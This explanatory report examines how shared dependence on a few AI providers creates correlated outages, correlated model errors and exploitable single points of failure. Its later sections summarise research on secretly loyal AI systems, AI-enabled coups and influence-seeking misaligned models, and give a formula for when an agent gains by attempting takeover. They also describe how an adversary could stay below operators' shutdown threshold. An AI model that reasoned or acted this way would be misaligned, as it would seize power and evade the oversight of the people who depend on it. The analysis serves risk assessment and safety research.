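OpenAI's failure could also have been a coincidence. The company had four incidents in four days in late July. Even if it had only one two-hour outage every four days, at random times, the chance of one overlapping with a given three-hour outage elsewhere would be about 5 per cent. If Anthropic had twenty such outages in a year, about one would be expected to overlap with an OpenAI outage by chance.

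The practical damage seems to have been modest. All three services were back the same morning, and nobody is known to have exploited the outage. But an organisation that could not go three hours without them could have suffered serious harm.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that businesses should use several models and plan for outages. On 3 September, the benefit would have depended on the backup. A firm that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have had neither for about two and three-quarter hours. With ChatGPT in reserve, it could have worked for about 80 minutes before ChatGPT failed too. Google's Gemini would probably have kept it going. Complaints about Gemini rose that morning, but Google never confirmed a general outage, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, a coding tool that lets users choose between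 models, blamed its disruption on the trouble at Grok and Claude.

### Counting disruptions from user complaints

The network-testing company Ookla has tried to measure how often AI services fail, using American data from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. The data run from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and contain 3.72 million reports about four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and two clouds (Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure). Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reported that major disruption days for the AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

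Ookla counted the 51 disruption days by service rather than by date, so a morning that stopped all four services would count as four. A service had a disruption day when it received more than ten times its median number of daily reports over the whole period. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

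Claude's total is probably due in large part to its growth. People reported hardly any problems with it in early 2025, when it had far fewer users, and this lowers its median for the whole period. If a service had ten times as many users in March 2026 as on its median day, and the same proportion of them complained, an ordinary day in March would be close to the threshold of ten times the median. ChatGPT was already popular in early 2025, so it needed far more complaints to reach its threshold. It had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, even though it accounted for four of the five days with the most complaints about any AI service in the whole period. Without Claude, the first-quarter total still rose, from at most 6 to 12, but by much less.

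User reports are a weak measure for other reasons too. They depend on how many people know about the reporting website, and users may blame the wrong company when several services have trouble at once. Services that collect reports can also get very different results for the same morning. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide on 3 September, the most for any ChatGPT outage in over a year. The monitoring service Pulsetic logged a peak of only 11 user reports an hour for ChatGPT in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), but 185 an hour for Claude in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

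Disruption days also don't show whether services failed for a shared reason. Claude had a disruption day on 39 of the 90 days in the first quarter of 2026, so any disruption day for ChatGPT had about a 43 per cent chance of being one for Claude too, even if their failures were unrelated. Detecting shared causes would require checking whether the services failed together more often than that, preferably hour by hour.

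Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, argued that AI is becoming "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because its users face the risks of both the cloud and the AI provider. A service that needs both will fail when either does, so if each is independently down 1 per cent of the time, the service is down almost 2 per cent of the time. Adding a second provider should help, since the customer then loses service only when both providers fail, but the benefit depends on how much infrastructure the two share.

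### Why a second provider helps less than it seems

Suppose two AI services are each down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 1 per cent of those hours, or about 0.9 hours a year. A hospital that could use either service would almost never be without one.

The beta-factor model, which engineers have long used in safety studies of nuclear power stations, allows for common-cause failures with one extra number, β (beta). This is the share of each service's downtime that comes from causes that stop both. If each service is down for a fraction U of the time, the fraction of time when both are down is roughly

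βU + ((1 − β)U)².

The first term is the downtime from shared causes, and the second is the time when separate faults happen to coincide. With U = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 9.5 hours a year. The hospital is without both services for more than ten times as long as it would be if all their failures were independent, even though only a tenth of each service's downtime comes from shared causes.

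A third service hardly helps if the shared causes stop it too. The time without any service falls only from 9.5 to about 8.8 hours, whereas it would fall from 0.9 hours to about half a minute if failures were fully independent. A hospital that wants to cut the 9.5 hours should therefore look for a backup that shares less with its main provider, even if that backup is somewhat less reliable.

A single three-hour outage that stops both services makes up about 3.4 per cent of the 88 hours. With β at that value, the time without either service rises from 0.9 to about 3.8 hours a year.

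The value of β for any two providers is unknown, but OpenAI's accounts of its outages show that some of its downtime begins with suppliers. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration at an outside networking company made several of OpenAI's websites unreachable for about three hours, while its mobile apps and API kept working (OpenAI, 2025). On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes on more devices than intended, which disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API (OpenAI, 2026). Such faults add to β only if the rival relies on the same supplier, and often only if it also relies on the same part of that supplier's network. OpenAI has also caused outages itself, for example by installing a configuration update that didn't work with one of its internal services. Estimating β would require sorting each company's outages by cause, which is impossible when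 a company gives a description as vague as "infrastructure issue".

### Failures that spread through backups

The beta-factor model doesn't distinguish between a cause that hits two services directly and a failure in one that then brings down the other. The difference matters for prevention, because separate data centres protect against a power cut at one of them but not against the extra load on the services still running.

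Failover, the automatic transfer of work from a failed system to a spare one, can spread a failure. Suppose a provider has three data centres, each able to handle 100 requests a second and each receiving 70. If one fails, the other two have to share all 210 requests, or 105 each, so they slow down or fail as well. If each had been receiving 60, the remaining two would have received 90 each and stayed within capacity. Three equal sites can survive the loss of one only if they normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity.

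Users make an overload worse by trying again. If half of all requests fail and everyone keeps trying until they succeed, each person makes two attempts on average, which doubles the load. The extra load causes more failures and therefore more attempts. This loop can continue even after engineers have repaired the original fault.

OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* describes an outage in which something like this may have happened. A database failed at 3:30 a.m., and the supplier restored it at 4:25. But OpenAI's web servers then began to fail their health checks, the automatic tests that decide whether a server is fit to receive traffic. This left too few servers to handle everyone's requests, and the errors continued until 7:08. OpenAI believed at the time that users repeating their requests had caused this second failure.

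Automatic protection can also disrupt the services it protects. During the outage of 23 July 2026, service had recovered by 11:16 a.m. when the infrastructure provider's defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a system) began to drop OpenAI's traffic in other regions. Service did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m. Nine days earlier, a change to web routing had concentrated traffic on a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it for about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).

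Moving work elsewhere still often helps. In another incident, cloud maintenance disabled one region's copy of an identity database, and the region's remaining databases couldn't handle the load. OpenAI restored service by sending traffic to other regions. After the July outage, it planned to expand failover between regions and improve its capacity planning so that the receiving systems would have room for the redirected traffic.

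Rival companies don't do this planning with each other. In June 2024 ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down on the same day, and Perplexity reported on its site that a surge in requests had put it over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Some of those requests may have come from people who couldn't use the other two, although the report doesn't establish their source. Two providers of equal size could each absorb all of the other's work only if both normally left at least half of their computers idle. A company that pays billions for chips has little reason to do that for a competitor's customers. It can protect its own customers by turning newcomers away during a surge, but those newcomers might include a hospital that had counted on it as a backup.

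## Why different AI models make the same mistakes

Two AI services that share no data centre or network can still fail on the same cases, because their models can make the same mistakes. Suppose a hospital asks three reviewers to read every referral and goes with the majority, and each reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

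3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If three reviewers each get 10 per cent of referrals wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10 per cent and two of them add nothing. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all three get the same 5 per cent of referrals wrong and err independently on the rest, so that each still has a total error rate of 10 per cent. The majority is then wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, and adding more reviewers of the same kind could not bring that below 5 per cent.

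The same arithmetic applies if the reviewers are AI models from three companies.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Both firms can end up worse off if they switch from their own rankings to a shared algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The firms can't see these values, only a ranking that may be wrong.

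In one version of the model, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let this factor be 2 for a firm's own ranking, which then has the best candidate on top 57.1 per cent of the time. Let it be 2.15 for the algorithm, which has the best candidate on top 59.5 per cent of the time. The firms' own rankings go wrong independently, but two firms that use the algorithm get identical lists. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

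| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each gets 6.17 instead of the 6.21 it would have had if neither had. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the weakest candidate second, that firm may hire that candidate. Its own ranking would have given it a separate chance to notice that someone better was still available.

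Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap exists whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that hires second therefore has a reason to want a fresh ranking. The other condition is that this firm does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

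The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the firms' own rankings, so a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking. The proof then increases the algorithm's accuracy until that firm is indifferent between the two. At this point, two firms that share the algorithm each do only as well as a firm that uses its own ranking against a rival with the algorithm. That is worse than if both firms used their own rankings, because the algorithm makes the rival a stronger competitor. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, both firms adopt it, but they are still worse off than if both had used their own rankings.

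The effect is usually small. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. The firms would not both adopt a less accurate algorithm, and they would gain from sharing a more accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case in which sharing reduces the total value by about 4 per cent, and another, with three firms, in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. For some patterns of error, sharing makes no difference. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better by using a shared ranking strategically than by just following it.

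### How often models err together

Different language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the figure Gradient Institute cites, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

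Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. But some of the agreement is hard to explain this way. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A hospital that bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost no protection when both were wrong.

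Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of their applicants for the same kind of job, and made their decisions independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. With different models, the figure was about 20 per cent. Using different models therefore helped a great deal but fell well short of independence, though some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job.

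Models agree more often on their mistakes when they are more accurate or when they share a company or architecture (the basic design of the network). The relative importance of these factors depends on the models compared. Among the 71 models, agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points higher when they came from the same company. Among the 349 models, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 6.6, and a shared architecture added 7.6.

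Comparing accurate models is tricky because they have less room to disagree. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on about 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

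Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For the two models in the example, it is 0.813 on questions with four options. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of the questions, κ is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option. By this measure too, leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend, because as a model makes fewer real mistakes, questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

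Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate the judged models were. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent right compared with 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

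### Shared errors in a simulated market

Models trading in the same market can affect one another's decisions by moving prices, which doesn't happen when they answer exam questions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each chose to buy or sell. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

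Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure, but their evidence is weak. The experiment used two models from each of three companies and one from a fourth, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. That is too few to rule out a sizeable effect of sharing a provider, and Kim and colleagues found one in larger samples. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

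The finding that models' decisions are correlated at all does not depend on that comparison. If N traders' remainders each have variance σ² and their average correlation is ρ, the variance of the average remainder is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding more models as traders shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and adding models could not reduce the variance of the average below 0.010. So even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance, whereas eight independent models would remove seven-eighths.

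Agreement between models is useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share grew. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, with the false statement that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only models were trading, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, whereas it had always done so with neutral commentary.

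Each of these markets contained only one kind of model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have coped better. It also lacks a comparison with human traders, who might have believed the commentary too.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Different companies train their models on overlapping text and other data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how a gap in shared data can make many models fail the same people. Suppose one creditworthy loan applicant in 1,000 has an unusual work history. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has about a 37 per cent chance of including nobody like that. If five lenders train their models on a sample with no such applicant, all five may reject these applicants, because none of the models has any evidence about them.

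If each of the five lenders had its own independent sample of 1,000 cases, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be about 0.7 per cent, the same as for one shared sample of 5,000 cases. The protection against this kind of failure comes from the extra data, whether or not the lenders pool it. Other errors come from chance during training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same data can help with these errors, because another run may avoid them.

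Most leading language models also have similar architectures, and their developers train them further to give answers that people prefer. Ross and colleagues suggest that this may push capable models towards the same responses. They also raise the possibility that models trained on similar data form increasingly similar internal representations of the world as they improve, though other researchers have challenged this idea. Ross and colleagues did not test either explanation.

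Many models also learn directly from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can pass on the teacher's weaknesses along with its skills. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated how many different malicious inputs it takes to make every model in a group produce harmful output. For eight models from five providers, the average was 5.4 inputs. It fell to 4.1 after the models were trained on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

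Testing models one at a time can miss much of the vulnerability they share after training on the same model's outputs. In a group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the average model's resistance to attack by 5.3 per cent, while the number of inputs needed to defeat 85 per cent of the group fell by 15 per cent. These figures depend on the quality of the researchers' attacks, and a better attack might need fewer inputs. Extra training of any kind can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the use of DeepSeek-R1's outputs may not explain the whole decline. Still, a customer who buys models from two companies could get two that were trained on the same model's outputs.

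### The case that monoculture is mostly harmless

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the harm. Raghavan is also one of the two researchers behind the hiring model, so this argument comes from an insider. The paper mainly compares a job market in which every firm uses the same algorithm with a market in which each firm uses a different one.

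Kathleen Creel and several colleagues have made the best-known objection to a single algorithm, which is that anyone it ranks badly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left over whichever algorithms the firms use. A candidate can also miss out everywhere when firms use different algorithms, since someone whom all 90 rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this reply. When each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, on average, if all the firms used the same model.

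A single algorithm might still exclude a whole race or sex. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm is more likely to do this than a mixture if every available algorithm ranks some group last, because a mixture might let a few members of each group through. If no algorithm is that biased, a single one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture could by accident. They add that bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

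Another version of the objection is that different algorithms at least give everyone a chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates differ in merit, so it isn't obvious that fairness requires giving everyone a chance. Even if it does, a fixed ranking could come closer to the fair distribution of chances than a bad lottery. They also doubt that the same people would lose out every year, since any decent algorithm would consider new qualifications and recent work.

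A single algorithm might also leave people with less control over their prospects. With different algorithms, a rejected candidate can improve an application and try elsewhere, though that also favors people with the time and money to apply widely. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. A single algorithm also gives people only one system to game. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging several algorithms' scores, because tricks that raise one score may not raise the others.

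Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, so firms with different algorithms should hire better people overall. They make three replies. Real algorithms have correlated errors, so diversity helps less than the theory predicts. Firms can also profit from finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm has missed, which limits the damage. Finally, in one mathematical model where firms choose freely between shared and separate rankings, the total value of their hires is always at least half of the best possible total, and usually much closer to the best.

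Their main reply is that one algorithm, which they call an ensemble, can combine the information in all the others. For instance, averaging 25 independent, equally noisy estimates of a candidate's ability cuts the typical error to a fifth of a single estimate's. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired worst when they shared a single noisy estimate of each person. They did better with separate estimates, and slightly better still when they all used the average of those.

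Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection concerns learning over time. A good candidate may have bad luck early on, and a system that always picks whoever looks best may never pick that person again. Separate systems are less likely to all exclude the same people. The paper proves that, when firms can make the same choice without interfering with each other, separate systems are more likely to identify the better of two options after enough time. An ensemble greatly reduces this problem in hiring. In a simulation of 200 rounds with 100 candidates, firms that pooled their initial information made better hires overall than firms that kept it separate, and ended up about as good at identifying the best candidates.

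Hedden and Raghavan concede that ensembles may be impractical. Someone would have to collect the data and build the models that separate firms would otherwise have built, and combining the views of hundreds of hiring managers might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

### Average errors and catastrophic errors

The reply about exclusion works because a job that one candidate loses goes to another. Many other errors have no such offsetting benefit. If a model fails to flag a dangerous combination of drugs, no other patient gains, and the number of people harmed grows with the number of hospitals that use the model. Hedden and Raghavan say that medicine has a different structure from hiring, and they leave medicine to future work.

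Their claim about ensembles concerns the average quality of decisions, but a system can make better decisions on average and still be more likely to fail completely. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that stops its hospital's work. On average, 0.1 hospitals stop each year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten stop in the same year is negligible.

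Now suppose all ten hospitals use one ensemble, which takes a vote among the same ten models. A fault in one model no longer matters because the other nine outvote it. But if the software that combines the votes fails, all ten hospitals stop at once. If that has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, an average of 0.01 hospitals stop a year, a tenth as many as before. The chance that all ten stop at once, however, rises from almost nothing to 1 in 1,000. Ten simultaneous failures can do far more than ten times the harm of one, because patients can't go to another hospital. The ensemble could therefore be the worse choice for a society that cares most about avoiding a collapse, even though fewer hospitals stop on average.

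Correlated errors weaken this case for diversity. Suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a fault that stops all ten models, perhaps because they learned from the same flawed data. The chance of total failure is then 0.1 per cent for the hospitals with separate models and about 0.2 per cent for the hospitals with the ensemble, so diversity would halve the risk instead of almost removing it.

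The value of diversity therefore depends on how often all the models fail on the same case, which Cohen and colleagues call the conjunctive error. Each model's average accuracy is a poor guide to this rate. Three models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time could all be wrong together on anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent of cases. Researchers could calculate the conjunctive error from existing test results, but only for the kinds of question in the tests, and a catastrophic fault may well involve a situation that nobody thought to test.

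## How a shared dependence could be exploited

A fault that appears only in an untested situation may never occur by accident, but someone who wants to trigger it can look for that situation and create it.

An attacker can choose when a failure happens. If two AI services fail independently for 88 hours a year each, a hospital that can use either will be without both for about 0.9 hours a year. But an attacker who can stop one service at will can wait until the other fails on its own, then stop the first. The hospital could then be without both for up to 88 hours a year.

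An adversary can also choose how far a failure spreads. If three models each get 10 per cent of referrals wrong, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1 per cent. An attacker who can find those cases can submit only those, so all three models fail every time.

Defences can fail along with the system they protect. Suppose the bank uses one instance of a model to flag suspicious payments and another to check the first for tampering. The date bug might not affect the second instance, which rarely uses dates, but someone who controls the model controls both. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) expects AI systems to eventually do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people won't be able to follow what the systems are doing.

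Businesses' desire for privacy also pushes providers to rely more on automated monitoring. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new Anthropic service that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain customers' data. When a provider keeps no conversations, people have little to review afterwards.

### An outsider who compromises a provider

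An outsider who breaks into a provider might be able to use its models, stop them or change them. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, a powerful model released only to 40 large technology firms so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, a small group from a private online forum got in through a system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors. People who can use such a model may do harm with it, but their access doesn't let them control what it does for a hospital or a bank.

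An attacker who stopped a model would affect all its customers, but they would notice immediately and the provider could start repairs. Secretly changing the model could do more damage, for example by making the ministry reject valid claims for months. The change would have to pass the provider's tests and then go unnoticed by every customer. If 1,000 customers each independently had a 1 per cent chance of noticing it in a given month, the chance that none of them noticed it that month would be about 0.004 per cent. A large customer base therefore gives some protection against crude tampering. An attacker could avoid most of the risk of detection by making the model misbehave only for a few targets, or only on a chosen day.

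Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a compromised AI system could help topple a government. In one scenario, most of a country's military personnel take strategic advice from the same system because it is better than its rivals. A few senior officers hack the system and use it to tell the others that a coup already has broad support in the armed forces. They then occupy the main government buildings without serious opposition.

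In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why false advice might be enough for a coup. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Each backs whoever he expects the others to back, so a minority can win by convincing everyone that the outcome is settled. Plotters have often tried to do this by seizing a radio station. An AI adviser that every officer consults could serve the same purpose if officers believed it over their colleagues, but a few phone calls between commanders might expose the lie.

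Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider armies that have replaced many of their soldiers with autonomous robots. If AI systems from one company design most of these robots in a hurry, they may reuse the same software, so a few flaws could make most of the force vulnerable. An attacker wouldn't need to control all of it, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

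### An insider who builds in a loyalty

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who already hold power and wouldn't have to break into AI systems. Their report identifies three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier for these people.

One risk is that AI workers could be openly loyal to a single leader. Even dictators today rely on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI systems that replaced these people might not refuse. This could happen without a plot. If an army trained its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but didn't tell them which comes first when the two conflict, the robots would carry out illegal orders in some situations. Clear rules are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree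 about what the law is.

Someone could also exploit a shared dependence through a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. An AI company's chief executive could order the AI systems that do its research to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Eventually the army might buy a system descended from those models. Inspectors checking the system at purchase might miss the loyalty, especially if the company's AI was more capable than theirs.

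The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI systems that are very good at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. A small group with such systems could outmanoeuvre everyone else or secretly build its own weapons. Exclusive access also makes the two kinds of loyalty more dangerous, because the group could use its systems to hide a loyalty that nobody else had the skill to find.

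AI systems with open or secret loyalties can give someone control of an institution only if the institution already uses them, so these dangers come from dependence. Exclusive access to AI can be dangerous even without dependence. A group that secretly built its own drones could threaten a government whose ministries had never bought an AI system. The coup report therefore only partly supports the argument about dependence, and keeping human staff would not protect against every danger it describes.

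A coup may be possible even if an army relies on one provider for only a small share of its AI systems. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of the systems were secretly loyal and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. If an army bought from ten suppliers and trained every system to stand aside in a constitutional dispute, one supplier could still take control of it. The 10 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and it doesn't account for human soldiers who might resist.

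All three risk factors require AI far beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. Its scenarios depend on systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and in some cases on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that developers could at that time train models to deceive users, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

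There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution. The report argues that AI could remove the need for those soldiers, a claim that cannot be tested against past coups.

The report also predicts that the number of leading AI developers will shrink, which would make exclusive access more likely. So far, a different model has taken the lead in Epoch AI's index every few weeks, though public rankings leave out models that companies keep for their own use.

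### A model that seeks influence

A misaligned model could exploit dependence without a human planning it. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how training could produce such a model. Developers adjust a model many times and keep the changes that improve its score. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence for themselves, and they would also score well, because performing well is how a system becomes widely used.

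Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. It might do so often, because many more goals would give a system a reason to seek influence than would match what its developers intend. But training changes a model gradually, so a model might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by faking it.

If influence-seeking systems survived training, rewarding good behaviour wouldn't remove them, because behaving well would be their best strategy too. They would do useful work, and people would give them more of it. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, and people would then tighten the rules. If people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that warned them of something worse.

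As long as people can recover from any failure, a system that turns against them loses whatever influence it has. Christiano argues that as reliance on automated systems grows, society could at some point no longer recover if many of them failed together. An influence-seeking system might then gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continued good behaviour, so its incentives would change even though its goals had not.

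Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would put others in unfamiliar conditions where they would fail too. Frightened people would also make mistakes. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this would leave behind capable systems that people could not remove. The failure could also happen quietly. For example, generals might give an order to an automated army and get no response.

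### When acting pays

A short calculation shows why the incentives change. Let C be the value to an agent of continuing to comply, S the value of a successful takeover and F the value of trying and getting caught. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. The agent gains by acting when this exceeds C, which means when

p > (C − F) / (S − F).

Suppose an agent values compliance at 50, disobeying successfully at 100 and getting caught at 0. Disobeying is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If people could easily restore control, that chance might be 1 per cent, so even a thoroughly misaligned system would behave well.

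Dependence can make a takeover attempt more likely to succeed, because people who can't work without a system find it harder to resist. It can also lower the chance of success that an agent needs for an attempt to be worthwhile. A ministry that can't process claims without its model might keep using it after catching it, perhaps with a few new restrictions. Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent and compliance is worth 50. If getting caught is worth 30 instead of 0, the agent needs only a 29 per cent chance of success (20/70) instead of 50 per cent. If a war then reduces the value of compliance to 40, it needs only 14 per cent (10/70).

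A commenter on *What failure looks like* objected that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose. If success is worth 100 to a system, compliance 90 and getting caught 0, the system needs at least a 90 per cent chance of success to justify trying, and it has a good reason to stop other systems from causing a catastrophe. The commenter compared these systems to world leaders, who could cause chaos by all launching coups at once but don't. Another commenter replied that AI systems might expect people to take their influence away eventually, which would make compliance worth less. The first commenter thought the outcome would depend on whether the systems that stood to gain from a catastrophe could coordinate against those that opposed it.

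The formula also assumes an agent that cares about the long run and is indifferent to risk. A model that pursues only its current task would gain little from a takeover, and a risk-averse model would attempt one only with a higher chance of success than the formula gives.

### When shutting down pays

The people who run a system have a similar decision to make. They gain by shutting it down when their credence that it is compromised, meaning the probability they give to this, exceeds

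cost of shutdown / harm avoided.

Suppose shutting down a compromised system would prevent 100 units of harm. If a hospital has a good backup and switching to it would do only 1 unit of harm, it should shut the system down once it thinks the chance of compromise is above 1 per cent. If it has no backup and few staff who can rank referrals, so that a shutdown would do 40 units of harm, it should wait until it thinks the chance is above 40 per cent.

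The evidence needed differs by more than these percentages suggest. Suppose the hospital starts by thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system is compromised. To raise that estimate to 1 per cent, it needs evidence about 10 times as likely to appear if the system is compromised as if it is sound. To raise it to 40 per cent, the evidence must be about 670 times as likely. An odd log entry might be enough to reach 1 per cent, but reaching 40 per cent might take something close to proof. An adversary who understood this could leave some traces without provoking a shutdown.

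Dependence doesn't always raise the threshold for a shutdown, because a system that does more work can also do more harm. If the harm a shutdown prevents rose from 100 units to 4,000 while the harm it causes rose from 1 to 40, the threshold would stay at 1 per cent. But operators may not count all the harm a shutdown would prevent. A hospital that shuts down its model has to cancel operations that day, while much of the harm from a compromised model might fall on other people or come years later. If a shutdown would prevent 100 units of harm and cause 40, it would be worthwhile above 40 per cent credence, but to a hospital that counted only half of the harm prevented, it would seem worthwhile only above 80 per cent. Delay also raises the threshold, because a later shutdown prevents less harm.

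### From one failure to general loss of control

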